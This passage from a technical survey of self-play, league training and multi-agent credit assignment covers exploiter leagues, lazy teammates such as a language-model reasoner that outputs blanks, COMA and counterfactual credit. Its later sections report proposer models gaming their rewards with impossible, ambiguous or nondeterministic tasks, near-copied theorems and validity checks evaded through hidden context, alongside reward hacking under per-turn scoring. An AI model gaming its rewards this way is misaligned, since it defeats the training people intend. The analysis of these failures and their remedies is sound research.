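| First player | +0.1 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Second player | +1.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.1 |

In a game without draws, the size of the average update depends on the gap between the advantages of a win and a loss. This gap is normally 2 for both roles, but DEPT reduces it to about 1 for the first player and raises it to about 3 for the second. The losing role therefore gets much larger updates than the winning one, which may help it find an answer.

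The method is riskier when most games are draws. Its baseline depends on the outcome, which changes the model's training objective. If the average has ranged from −0.6 to +0.6, a draw can have an advantage of −0.6 and a loss an advantage of −0.4, so training would favor losing over drawing.

Wang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-4B on three language games and tested it against three commercial models. Its average win rate in the negotiation game was 32.4%, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL's method. In a game where players try to trick each other into saying a secret word, the figures were 56.7% and 45.9%. SPIRAL's method raised scores on the eight reasoning tests from 31.1% to 34.7% here, a smaller gain than in its original experiment, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the games.

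### Training against a population

Population training helps protect against cycles and blind spots, because a learner that has to beat many different policies can't rely on a weakness that only one of them has. The main methods differ in how they choose opponents.

#### Fictitious self-play

In fictitious play, an idea from game theory, each player plays a best response to the average of the other's past moves. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors this way against its own history, starting with rock and breaking ties against the move it just played. Its first ten moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. Their average is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, which has an exploitability of only 0.1. After 100 moves, the average's exploitability is 0.01.

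In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the average policy approaches an equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. Here the latest policy is always a single move, with an exploitability of 1, even after a million rounds. To benefit from the guarantee, an agent must play the average policy, either by picking one of its old versions at random for each game or by training a second network to imitate them all.

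The guarantee also assumes exact best responses. Fictitious self-play with neural networks, which makes small updates against random past copies, only approximates them. It must store the old copies, and it does much of its training against opponents that are now weak.

#### Policy-space response oracles

The rock-paper-scissors pool that grew one best response at a time was an example of the method called policy-space response oracles. It repeats four steps:

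1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Find a mixture of the policies that is an equilibrium if players may use only those in the pool.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

If the new policy can't do better against the mixture than the value of the game, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game and the process can stop. With exact best responses and finitely many strategies, this eventually happens, but the pool may first need a very large number of policies. Exploitability also need not fall steadily. In rock-paper-scissors, it stays at 1 until the pool contains all three moves.

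Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so a policy that beats the mixture may exist even if training fails to find one. Every new policy also needs its own training run, and filling the table takes more games as the pool grows. Ananda Kumar's comparison of 50 agents in Exploding Kittens, which is quick to play, required 612,500 games across 1,225 pairings.

#### Leagues with exploiters

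AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, summarize their roles:

- Main agents try to become good all-round players. They play past versions of themselves and other members of the league, meeting difficult opponents more often.
- Main exploiters play only the latest main agent and look for ways to beat it.
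- League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

When an exploiter finishes training, a frozen copy joins the pool, and the main agents have to learn to beat it. An exploiter that relies on a narrow trick can be useful even if it isn't a good player, because its job is to expose a weakness that self-play has missed.

A league is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. It can repair only the weaknesses that its exploiters find, and the repair may work only against those exploiters, as KataGo's developers discovered. Training a league also takes a lot of compute. Bairamian and colleagues put AlphaStar's training at 44 days on about 500,000 CPUs and 3,000 GPUs. A smaller system achieved comparable results in 57 days with about 13,000 CPUs and 144 GPUs. Exploiters take longer to train as the main agent improves, and can become the bottleneck.

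Bairamian and colleagues tried to speed up the exploiters' learning by adding a reward for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself. These exploiters learned faster than ordinary ones in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a boxing game.

The main agent's evaluations can be wrong, however. In Connect Four, the opponent looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that used the opponent's evaluations as a small addition to the normal reward learned well, but one that relied on them entirely ended with an average score of about −0.75. The method may be least useful for finding blind spots. KataGo rated its position as winning until just before it lost its ring of stones, so this extra reward would have discouraged the attack for most of the game.

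### Which opponents should a model train against?

In strategy-game experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small language model learned most from playing itself, which seems to favour self-play over both weak and strong opponents. Part of that result may come from how they scored moves. For each move in each position, they calculated the share of games the model went on to win, and they generally treated the move as good if that share was more than half.

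The threshold of one half was the same for every opponent. Against the strongest search program, the model won only about 5% of its games, and therefore few of its moves could count as good, even if they were the best available. In self-play the average result is 50%, so the threshold is a proper baseline. Rebalancing the data by copying examples doesn't change the moves' labels. A threshold based on the average result against each opponent might have made the opponents other than self-play look better.

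Ananda Kumar's league shows that the best choice also depends on whom the agent will meet. The league favored evenly matched opponents by giving each one a weight of x(1 − x), where x was the learner's win rate against it. The weight was therefore 0.25 at a 50% win rate and 0.09 at 90%. Even so, in the runs that produced the finalists, the learners ended up winning between 66% and 82% of their training games. This was partly because they always moved first, but a sampling rule also can't supply evenly matched opponents if the pool has too few.

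Two of the training recipes differed only in that one required the learner to choose from a set of fixed opponents, rather than from its own past copies, at least 40% of the time. The table compares these two recipes with two others. None of the agents had encountered the language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, in training.

| Training opponents | Games against fixed opponents late in training | Language models' win rate against the agents | Average place among the 20 finalists |
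|---|---|---|---|
| Varied pool and past copies, with the 40% rule | 58% | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| Same pool, without the rule | Not recorded | 14.8% | 14.0 |
| Agents from one algorithm and past copies | 31% | 11.6% | 5.4 |
| A random player and past copies | 3% | 12.4% | 10.0 |

The 40% rule roughly halved the language models' win rate, but agents trained with it did worse against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat players like itself, while varied opponents prepare it for unfamiliar ones. The rule also gave the best results against a random player and a hand-written program, but both were in the training pool, so those results are weaker evidence of how the agents would do against unfamiliar opponents.

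The explanation doesn't fit every row. The agents that played almost entirely against copies of themselves did better against the language models than those trained on the varied pool without the rule. Each recipe had only one run per training method, and the last two also differed in how the agents learned before joining the league.

An agent can also be strong against both groups. The overall champion, trained with the third recipe, beat each of the other 19 finalists and won 92.2% of its games against the language models. That win rate was not statistically different from the 92.8% achieved by the best agents trained under the 40% rule.

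## What happens when the mistake or the success is a teammate's?

A learner may gain reward when an opponent makes a mistake, but lose reward when a teammate does. It may also gain reward for doing nothing when a teammate does well. If a team shares a single reward, training can therefore reinforce an idle or harmful member because the team won, and discourage a good one because a teammate failed.

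Suppose agent B answers a question, and agent A either checks the answer or idles. B is right 75% of the time, and A's check fixes 40% of B's errors. The team receives +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. If A checks half the time, the average reward is 0.6, so the advantage is 0.4 for a success and −1.6 for a failure.

| Agent A | B's answer | Team reward | Share of episodes | Advantage for each agent |
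|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Right | +1 | 37.5% | +0.4 |
| Idles | Right | +1 | 37.5% | +0.4 |
| Checks and fixes the error | Wrong | +1 | 5% | +0.4 |
| Checks but misses the error | Wrong | −1 | 7.5% | −1.6 |
| Idles | Wrong | −1 | 12.5% | −1.6 |

In three quarters of the episodes where A idles, the update makes idling more likely. When A checks but misses the error, the update makes checking less likely, even though checking was the right choice. When A fixes B's error, the update also reinforces the error.

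These effects average out, as they do for an opponent's unprovoked mistakes. Checking has an average advantage of +0.1 and idling one of −0.1, so A should eventually learn to check. But it takes about 126 episodes of each action before the gap is twice its standard error. As B improves, it gets harder to tell from the team's reward whether A's work matters. When B is right 95% of the time, reaching the same threshold takes about 770 episodes of each action.

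### How lazy agents arise

A lazy agent is a team member that contributes little because it receives the shared reward anyway. The average update in the example favours checking, so the shared reward alone would not explain lasting laziness.

A difference in skill is one such cause. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two simulated footballers who share a reward for goals. If one is the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. Better credit assignment would not change this, because the team does score more when the stronger player shoots. But the weaker player then gets no practice, much like an agent that has stopped attacking.

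Sunehag and colleagues found that a single network controlling two agents learned to use only one of them. They got better results by learning a separate value for each agent, based on what that agent could see, and requiring the values to add up to the team's value. In Pommerman, where a shared win can reward a teammate that hides all game, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues made the teammate blow itself up at the start of each training game (*Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

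### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

Language models can become lazy teammates too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an existing method that trains a planner and a reasoner, which are the same model with different instructions, to solve mathematics problems together. They take turns, with the planner proposing the next step and the reasoner carrying it out. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same advantage.

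After training, the reasoner often output blanks. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner output nothing, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner then gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

To measure a turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that turn and compared its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

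This measures influence rather than usefulness, since a misleading turn can affect the next one as much as a helpful turn can. The test scores add little evidence of usefulness. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Instructing the trained reasoner never to give an empty reply raised the score to 75.6%.

#### Did short conversations cause the laziness?

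ReMA divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation to keep long conversations from dominating training. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one both succeed with the same advantage, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division favoured laziness.

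That explanation seems incomplete. They write that training also penalizes short conversations less when they fail, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger, just as it does the reward. Suppose lazy and active conversations succeed equally often, and the baseline is their average reward. If the number of turns doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, the rewards and penalties for lazy turns cancel, however short the conversations are. In this simple case, the division can strengthen a preference for lazy turns but can't create one. The preference might arise because lazy conversations succeed more often early in training.

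#### The remedy

Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added a reward for influence on the next turn. A single turn gives only a noisy estimate of influence, so they averaged over turns that expressed nearly the same idea in different conversations. Their printed formula gives influential turns a negative score. This is presumably a sign error, because the reasoner's influence rose under the new method.

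They also taught the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earned a reward if leaving out the earlier work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, given in billions of parameters.

| Model size | One agent trained alone | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with the remedy |
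|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

At every model size, the ReMA pair did worse than a single trained agent, and the pair trained with the remedy did better. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, the full method scored 52.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 47.9% with the division left in, 45.3% without the influence reward and 50.6% without restarts. Removing the division evidently helped, but it also gives long conversations larger updates, which might be useful for other reasons.

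More detailed rewards alone did not work. When Zhang and colleagues had another model score every turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which the agents learn to get high scores without solving the problems.

### What would the team have earned otherwise?

A more direct approach is to compare the team's reward with what it would have been without the agent's contribution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this idea, called difference rewards, to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001:

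difference reward = team reward − team reward without this agent

In practice, "without this agent" often means replacing its action with a default one. In the checking example, the natural default is idling. A simulator would replay each episode with A idle and B's answer unchanged, and A would receive the difference between the two results. The replayed result doesn't depend on what A did, so any action by A that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward.

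Difference rewards need a simulator, an extra run for every agent and a sensible default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid all three with a method called COMA. During training, a network called a critic learns Q, the team's expected return for any combination of actions. The advantage of A's action a, when B takes action b, is then:

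advantage = Q(a, b) − Σ π(a′) · Q(a′, b)

The sum is the baseline, which is the average value of A's possible actions, weighted by A's own policy, with B's action held fixed. If B's answer is wrong, checking is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 and idling is worth −1. A is equally likely to do either, so the baseline is −0.6. Checking therefore has an advantage of +0.4, and idling has −0.4. If B's answer is right, the team gets +1 either way, so both advantages are 0.

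| Agent A | B's answer | A's advantage, shared reward | A's difference reward | A's advantage, COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Right | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Idles | Right | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks and fixes the error | Wrong | +0.4 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Checks but misses the error | Wrong | −1.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Idles | Wrong | −1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

With either method, A gets no credit for idling while B succeeds and no penalty for a check that happens to miss the error. B's credit also becomes more accurate. When A fixes B's mistake, COMA gives B's wrong answer an advantage of −0.9, whereas the shared reward gives it +0.4.

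These methods reduce the noise but don't change what A should eventually learn, because the average gap between checking and idling is 0.2 in all three columns. With difference rewards, about 36 episodes of checking are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error, though each episode requires a replay. COMA needs no replays, but the figures in the table assume a perfect critic.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small *StarCraft* battles, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only that unit's surroundings. The table compares COMA with a similar method that used an ordinary baseline, the team's expected return from the current position.

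| Units on each side | Ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39% | 47% |

COMA won more often in all four battles, but in the last one, a simple hand-written rule (advance, then have every unit attack the same enemy) won 63% of the time.

### Rerunning a task without one agent

COMA's baseline requires a list of possible actions, but a language model's action may be an entire message, and nobody can list every message it might have written. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead reruns the task without one agent's message.

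Their team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. For each problem, the pair makes four attempts together and the Solver makes four alone. The Thinker's credit is the joint result minus the solo result, before some rescaling. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the possibilities are:

| Joint answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's counterfactual credit |
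|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the Solver can already do a problem by itself, but the Thinker's message causes it to get the answer wrong. The shared reward is 0, the same as for a problem that neither could solve, while the Thinker's counterfactual credit is −1. The Solver can't get credit in the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer. It learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results, and the joint result counts for more if the Thinker has usually helped.

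The method produced small gains on MATH500 and mixed results elsewhere. AMC23, for example, is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
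| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the MATH500 gains amount to 5 to 11 problems. With a different training algorithm, another model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The counterfactual method also used more computing power, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward runs extra training to compensate.

Subtracting the Solver's solo results may bring only modest gains. The solo attempts don't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so their results act like any other baseline. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting them leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, at least before the rescaling. It could still reduce noise, but the training algorithm already compares each attempt with others at the same problem, and pairing each joint attempt with its own solo attempt adds noise from the Solver's luck. Two equally good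 messages that both lead to right answers can receive credits of 0 and +1 only because the Solver happened to fail one of the solo attempts.

The trained Solvers did make some use of the Thinker's message. When Li and colleagues removed it at test time, MATH500 scores fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested.

### When contributions depend on each other

It is not always clear what "without this agent" should mean. In the earlier example, four robots earn a shared reward of 1 by carrying a crate while a fifth stands still. If the crate takes four robots to lift, removing any carrier makes the team fail, so each carrier gets a difference reward of 1 and the idle robot gets 0. But if three are enough, removing any one carrier changes nothing, so all five robots get 0 even though the carriers did all the work. Each carrier could then learn that its effort is unnecessary, and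 if two stopped at once, the remaining two could not lift the crate.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. It gives each carrier 1/4 and the idle robot 0, whether the crate needs three robots or four. Calculating it exactly requires the result for every subset of the team, which means 32 for five agents and 1,024 for ten. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and its workers with credit based on Shapley values, along with rewards for the team's result and for using tools properly.

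*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further problem in language-model teams. Deleting an agent's message changes what later agents read, so a Solver used to receiving a plan may do badly without one, even if the deleted plan was poor. This biases the credit assigned to the message, and running more trials doesn't remove the bias. It shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written by the same amount, so the best message still ranks first, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

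Their alternative is to replace the message with another one from the same agent and rerun only what comes after it. Each message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives. In a two-agent team, they ranked messages using four reruns each and compared this with a ranking based on 16 separate reruns. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16. For a critic trained on the same data, it was only 0.29. Training with this method beat the stronger of two existing methods by 8.3 points on MATH500, averaged over five runs.

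Larger teams need more reruns. Four alternatives with four reruns each make 16 per message, or 160 for a chain of ten agents, although reruns from later messages are shorter. With eight reruns per problem, a team that writes five messages has fewer than two for each, which is too few to compare alternatives. The method also requires a record of everything that affects the rest of the run. If an agent has changed something in the outside world that the record can't restore, the rerun may not be a fair comparison.

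Estimating each agent's credit more accurately does not guarantee that the team will perform better. *COSAC* (2026) describes a test in which five agents take turns placing weights on a beam and try to keep it level. The paper's proposed method, also called COSAC, estimated each agent's credit more accurately than the alternatives. But when random errors shifted the weights, its final reward was 0.977, while two less accurate methods reached 0.980 and 0.989.

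### Help that the learner cannot see

Sometimes a teammate earns the learner a reward by doing something the learner never sees. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), call this a hidden gift and study it in a simple task. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 if both doors are opened, so the first agent must drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

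In Malenfant and Richards's task, an agent that keeps the key earns 0.5 and its partner earns nothing, while agents that share it earn 1.5 each. Yet after training with any of the nine methods tested, agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Those trained with COMA or the value-decomposition method even became worse at opening a single door. With some of the other methods, agents learned to open their own door but not to pass on the key.

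Showing the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Telling each agent its own previous action helped one method, an ordinary policy-gradient learner with a separate critic for each agent. The agents' networks had some memory, so this learner could connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. It succeeded far more often than random agents, even though it still couldn't see its partner's gift. COMA and two other multi-agent methods still failed with the same information.

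Malenfant and Richards suspect that noise from unrewarded agents overwhelmed the methods that share value estimates. Timing may also be a problem, because dropping the key earns no reward until the partner has learned to find and use it. Early in training, even a perfect counterfactual would give the action no credit, and the agent may have stopped dropping the key by the time the partner can use it.

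The successful learner's results varied a lot between runs. Malenfant and Richards made them more consistent by correcting for how the shared reward changes as the agents learn. The most stable version used only the agent's own policy, but researchers must know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is shared. LOLA, an older method that needs access to the partner's policy instead, reached a similar median success rate but was less stable.

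## What happens when an agent is paid for making its counterpart fail?

An opponent's mistake helps a game-playing agent win, but some training methods reward the counterpart's failure directly. The main example is a form of language-model self-play in which a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Often one model plays both roles, with different instructions. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The share of the solver's attempts that are correct is called the solve rate, and the proposer usually earns one minus that rate.

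Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails is meant to keep the tasks challenging as the solver improves. But a solver can also fail because a task is impossible or ambiguous, or because its answer key is wrong. More accurate credit assignment wouldn't help, because the proposer did cause these failures.

### What the proposer earns

Many systems give the proposer no reward for tasks the solver always or never gets right. Others give a reward of 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, where s is the solve rate, which is largest when s is 1/2. The table compares these rules on tasks that teach the solver nothing.

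| Solve rate | Example of a useless task | One minus solve rate | The same, excluding 0 and 1 | Rule that peaks at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solve a problem that has no solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | Guess the roll of an eight-sided die | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | Guess a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Add 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exclusion stops the proposer from profiting from impossible tasks, but the proposer still earns 0.875 for asking the solver to guess the die roll. The rule that gives the highest reward at a solve rate of 1/2 gives little for the die roll but the maximum for the coin toss. A rule based only on the solve rate cannot distinguish a coin toss from a problem the solver has learned to solve half the time.

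Wrong answer keys cause similar trouble. Suppose the solver gets a problem right in seven attempts out of eight and gives the same wrong answer as the key on the eighth. The recorded solve rate is 1/8, so the proposer earns 0.875 instead of the 0.125 it would have earned with a correct key.

The solve rate is also only an estimate. *More* (2026) describes a system that makes eight attempts at each task and gives the proposer nothing if all eight fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the proposer's expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. At p = 1/8 it is 0.53, because the solver fails all eight attempts on about a third of such tasks. This rule steers the proposer towards slightly easier tasks, but the proposer still earns most from tasks that the solver fails about three times out of four.

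### Checking that tasks are valid

The most direct correction is to discard bad tasks before any agent trains on them. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A proposer starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer. Lu and colleagues point out that the proposer could always win by writing incorrect questions, so they show the solver the documents the proposer found and keep a question only if the solver can answer it from them.

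A proposer can get around this check too. If it has found biographies of five people, it can ask which one was born first without saying who the five are. A solver given those biographies can answer easily, but one searching all of Wikipedia has almost no chance. Lu and colleagues added documents from unrelated searches to the solver's set so that such questions would fail the check.

| Training | Average on three general benchmarks | Average on four multi-step benchmarks |
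|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Check with seven unrelated documents added | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Without the check, self-play barely improved the model. Most of the benefit on general questions came from the basic check. The results on multi-step questions are less regular (adding one unrelated document gave 36.9%), so it isn't clear that adding four is best.

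Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Survive or Collapse*. Their proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver predicts what each program will print. The check runs every program twice and accepts it only if it works and prints the same thing both times. The experiment combined this check with different rewards. Some solvers had to match the program's real output, while others earned more the more their own attempts agreed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language whose programs always produce a single whole number.

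| Proposer's reward compares the solver's answers with | Solver's reward depends on | Python, with check | Python, no check | Simple language, with check | Simple language, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Proposer's claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

Before training, the solver's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the simple language. Without the check, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on how the computer displayed numbers. Even solvers rewarded for matching the real output learned nothing useful from these programs. In the simple language, where programs can't be ambiguous, these solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse because they learned to agree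 on wrong answers.

In the last row, the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver disagreed with it, so it could earn more by claiming a wrong output. With the check in place, the solver still improved because its reward did not depend on the proposer's claim.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tried could replace it. But every proposer in their experiments earned one minus the solve rate, even for tasks that nobody solved, which are usually excluded. Their results therefore don't rule out that a better proposer reward would have helped. The check also didn't keep the solver supplied with new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool, and learning stalled.

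### Valid tasks that teach little

In mathematics, a computer can rule out wrong marking. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They wanted the solver to prove a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems, and the proposer was supposed to write easier, related ones for practice. The proposer earned one minus the solve rate, but nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in each batch.

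Over a long training run, the proposer drifted towards long, artificial theorems. More than 80% of them had a conclusion of the form "A or B", and practising on them did not help the solver with the targets. These theorems were valid and moderately hard, so neither a validity check nor the exclusion rule would have removed them.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, also played by a language model. It scores each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target, and this score multiplies the proposer's reward. With the guide, "A or B" conclusions stayed about as common as in the target theorems. They projected that the full method would eventually reach a solve rate 7% higher than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each.

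The guide may not work as well in other subjects, because Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and noted their faults. It penalises those faults, and a proposer working in another subject might produce different ones.

A simpler way to remove the bad incentive would be not to train the proposer. Bailey and colleagues found that the solver soon mastered everything a fixed proposer could offer. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training only the solver raised its average score from 41.5% to 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when both roles were trained.

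### Aiming for moderate difficulty

The argument for a peak at 1/2 is that a solver learns most when its attempts have mixed results. At a solve rate of s, the variance of a right-or-wrong result is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 1/2 but about 0.11 at 1/8. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried this rule in Absolute Zero, a system in which one model writes and solves coding tasks. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower than when the reward was one minus the solve rate.

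The difference is small and comes from a single system, so it doesn't show that the rule is harmful. Chae and colleagues note that R-Zero, another system, used the same rule successfully, though they suspect its gains came from other parts of the design. Coin-toss tasks probably don't explain the lower accuracy, because Absolute Zero runs each program to validate it.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) removed the incentive to make tasks as hard as possible. Their proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. For arithmetic and algebra, they treat the solver's most common answer as correct, so a solver that keeps making the same mistake is rewarded for it. Accuracy still rose from 79% to 95% in three-digit multiplication, where questions are rarely ambiguous.

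Estimating difficulty takes a lot of computing power because the solver has to attempt every task several times. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces those attempts with a probe, a small predictor that estimates a task's difficulty in one pass. The proposer can exploit the probe's errors, so tasks that the probe rates highly but the solver fails become negative examples for training the next probe.

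### Comparing the solver with a second one

A solve rate is easier to interpret next to somebody else's. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, in which the proposer designs an environment for two agents, a learner and a second agent. The proposer's reward is an estimate of the learner's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned:

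proposer's reward = second agent's reward − learner's reward

If neither agent can complete a task, the difference is zero. It also averages zero for the die and the coin toss, because the second solver guesses no better than the first. If the second solver gets a task right five times out of eight and the learner only once, the proposer earns 0.5. The proposer therefore earns reward only from failures that another agent can avoid.

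The method needs a second agent that is better than the learner at something. If the two have the same abilities, even a useful task earns no reward. The comparison can also go wrong if the second agent has learned to reproduce the mistakes in an answer key, because wrongly marked tasks would then earn reward again.

### Rewarding what the solver learns

A proposer is meant to improve the solver, so its reward could depend on how much the solver improves. SOAR, a 2026 method, measures this by training a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and then testing the copy. This requires a separate training run for every group of tasks.

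*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without training a copy. It uses a small set of reference problems that represent what the solver should become good at. For each new task with a verified solution, it calculates the gradient g, which shows how the solver's parameters would change in training on that solution. It does the same for the reference problems to get g_ref. For a small training step of size η, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately:

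η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores length. The reward is 1 if training on the task would move the solver in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and negative if it would tend to make the solver worse at them. The proposer still gets no reward for tasks that the solver always or never gets right.

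The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference set.

| Proposer's reward | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (only the solver's answers earn rewards) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One minus solve rate, excluding 0 and 1 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

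On mathematics, rewarding difficulty did no better than giving the proposer no reward, though the no-reward condition was run only once. CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics. The coding result is more reliable, because CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. CompassPlay also spends time calculating gradients, and when each method had used about 69 hours of GPU time, its leads were only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

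CompassPlay's reward has its own loophole, because the proposer can earn it by copying. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote Lean theorems based on one the solver had already proved, with that theorem's proof as the reference. A copy of the original theorem points the solver in the same direction as the original. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought that share below 0.5%.

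With this correction, the solver needed 40% less GPU time to prove as many target theorems as a solver trained with the difficulty reward had proved by round 150. But by that round the two solvers had proved almost the same number, 2,031 and 2,010, and each method was run only once.

The same paper compares CompassPlay with its own version of SOAR, which used more GPU time than CompassPlay and ended with a lower coding score than the untrained model. This result is weak evidence against measuring improvement directly, because it comes from one short run of a version that differs from the original SOAR in five ways.

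Another option is to leave the solver's failures out of the proposer's reward. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes planning problems, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost. It earns a reward if optimisation software can solve the problem, if its own code finds the same solution and if the constraints interact in interesting ways. The solver still influences the proposer, because problems of medium difficulty set the target complexity for new ones. Jiang and colleagues report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

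### A negotiator rewarded only for profit

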